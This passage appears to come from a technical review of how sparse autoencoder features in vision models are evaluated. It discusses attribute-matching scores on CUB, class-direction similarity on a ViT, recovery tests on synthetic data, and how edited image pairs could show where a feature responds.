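Annotations cover only what people thought to label. A feature for the soft edge of a shadow may be real and useful to the model, but no attribute in CUB will match it. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some unmatched features represent low-level or background concepts. But a score can't be checked without ground truth, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that label-free scores mostly do not agree with one another.

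The objection is weaker against the matching score than it first appears, because the score averages over attributes, not features. If each attribute is matched to at most three features, CUB's 312 attributes can involve at most 936, so most of a 4,096-feature dictionary doesn't affect the score. The score shows whether the SAE has found concepts that people care about, but doesn't measure the quality of its other features.

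Known concepts can also come from the model itself. Fel and colleagues used the weights of an image classifier's last layer, which contain one direction for each class. They found the atom most similar to each class direction and averaged these similarities across classes. With 32,000 atoms on a ViT, the TopK SAE scored 0.29 and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.50. The best of 32,000 random directions would score about 0.15 in a 768-dimensional space. The class directions certainly matter to the classifier, regardless of how people name them. But a class may combine many concepts, so an SAE could score low on "cat" because it separated ears, fur and whiskers.

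All the true features are known in artificial data, but success at recovering them may not carry over to real activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, TopK was by far the best at recovering true features, but on real activations its frozen versions were competitive with fully trained ones.

### What image-level labels leave untested

The annotation, collage and WordNet tests use one activation vector per image, so they can't show where in the image a feature fires, as the segmentation-mask measures can. In one CUB example, features matched to orange upperparts also fired strongly on birds with orange underparts. The labels show that these matches are wrong, but not which part of the bird activated the features.

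Training on patch tokens wouldn't solve this if each map were reduced to a single on/off value. An Elsewhere feature that fires around a dog but never on it would still match the label "dog" perfectly. If the image editor removed the dog, the feature would switch off and get full credit in TAPAScore.

The existing image pairs could be used to test where features respond, with little extra work. Comparing the two images shows which patches the edit changed, and subtracting one of a feature's activation maps from the other shows where its response changed. These two regions should overlap for an ordinary dog feature, whereas an Elsewhere feature's response should change mostly outside the edited region.
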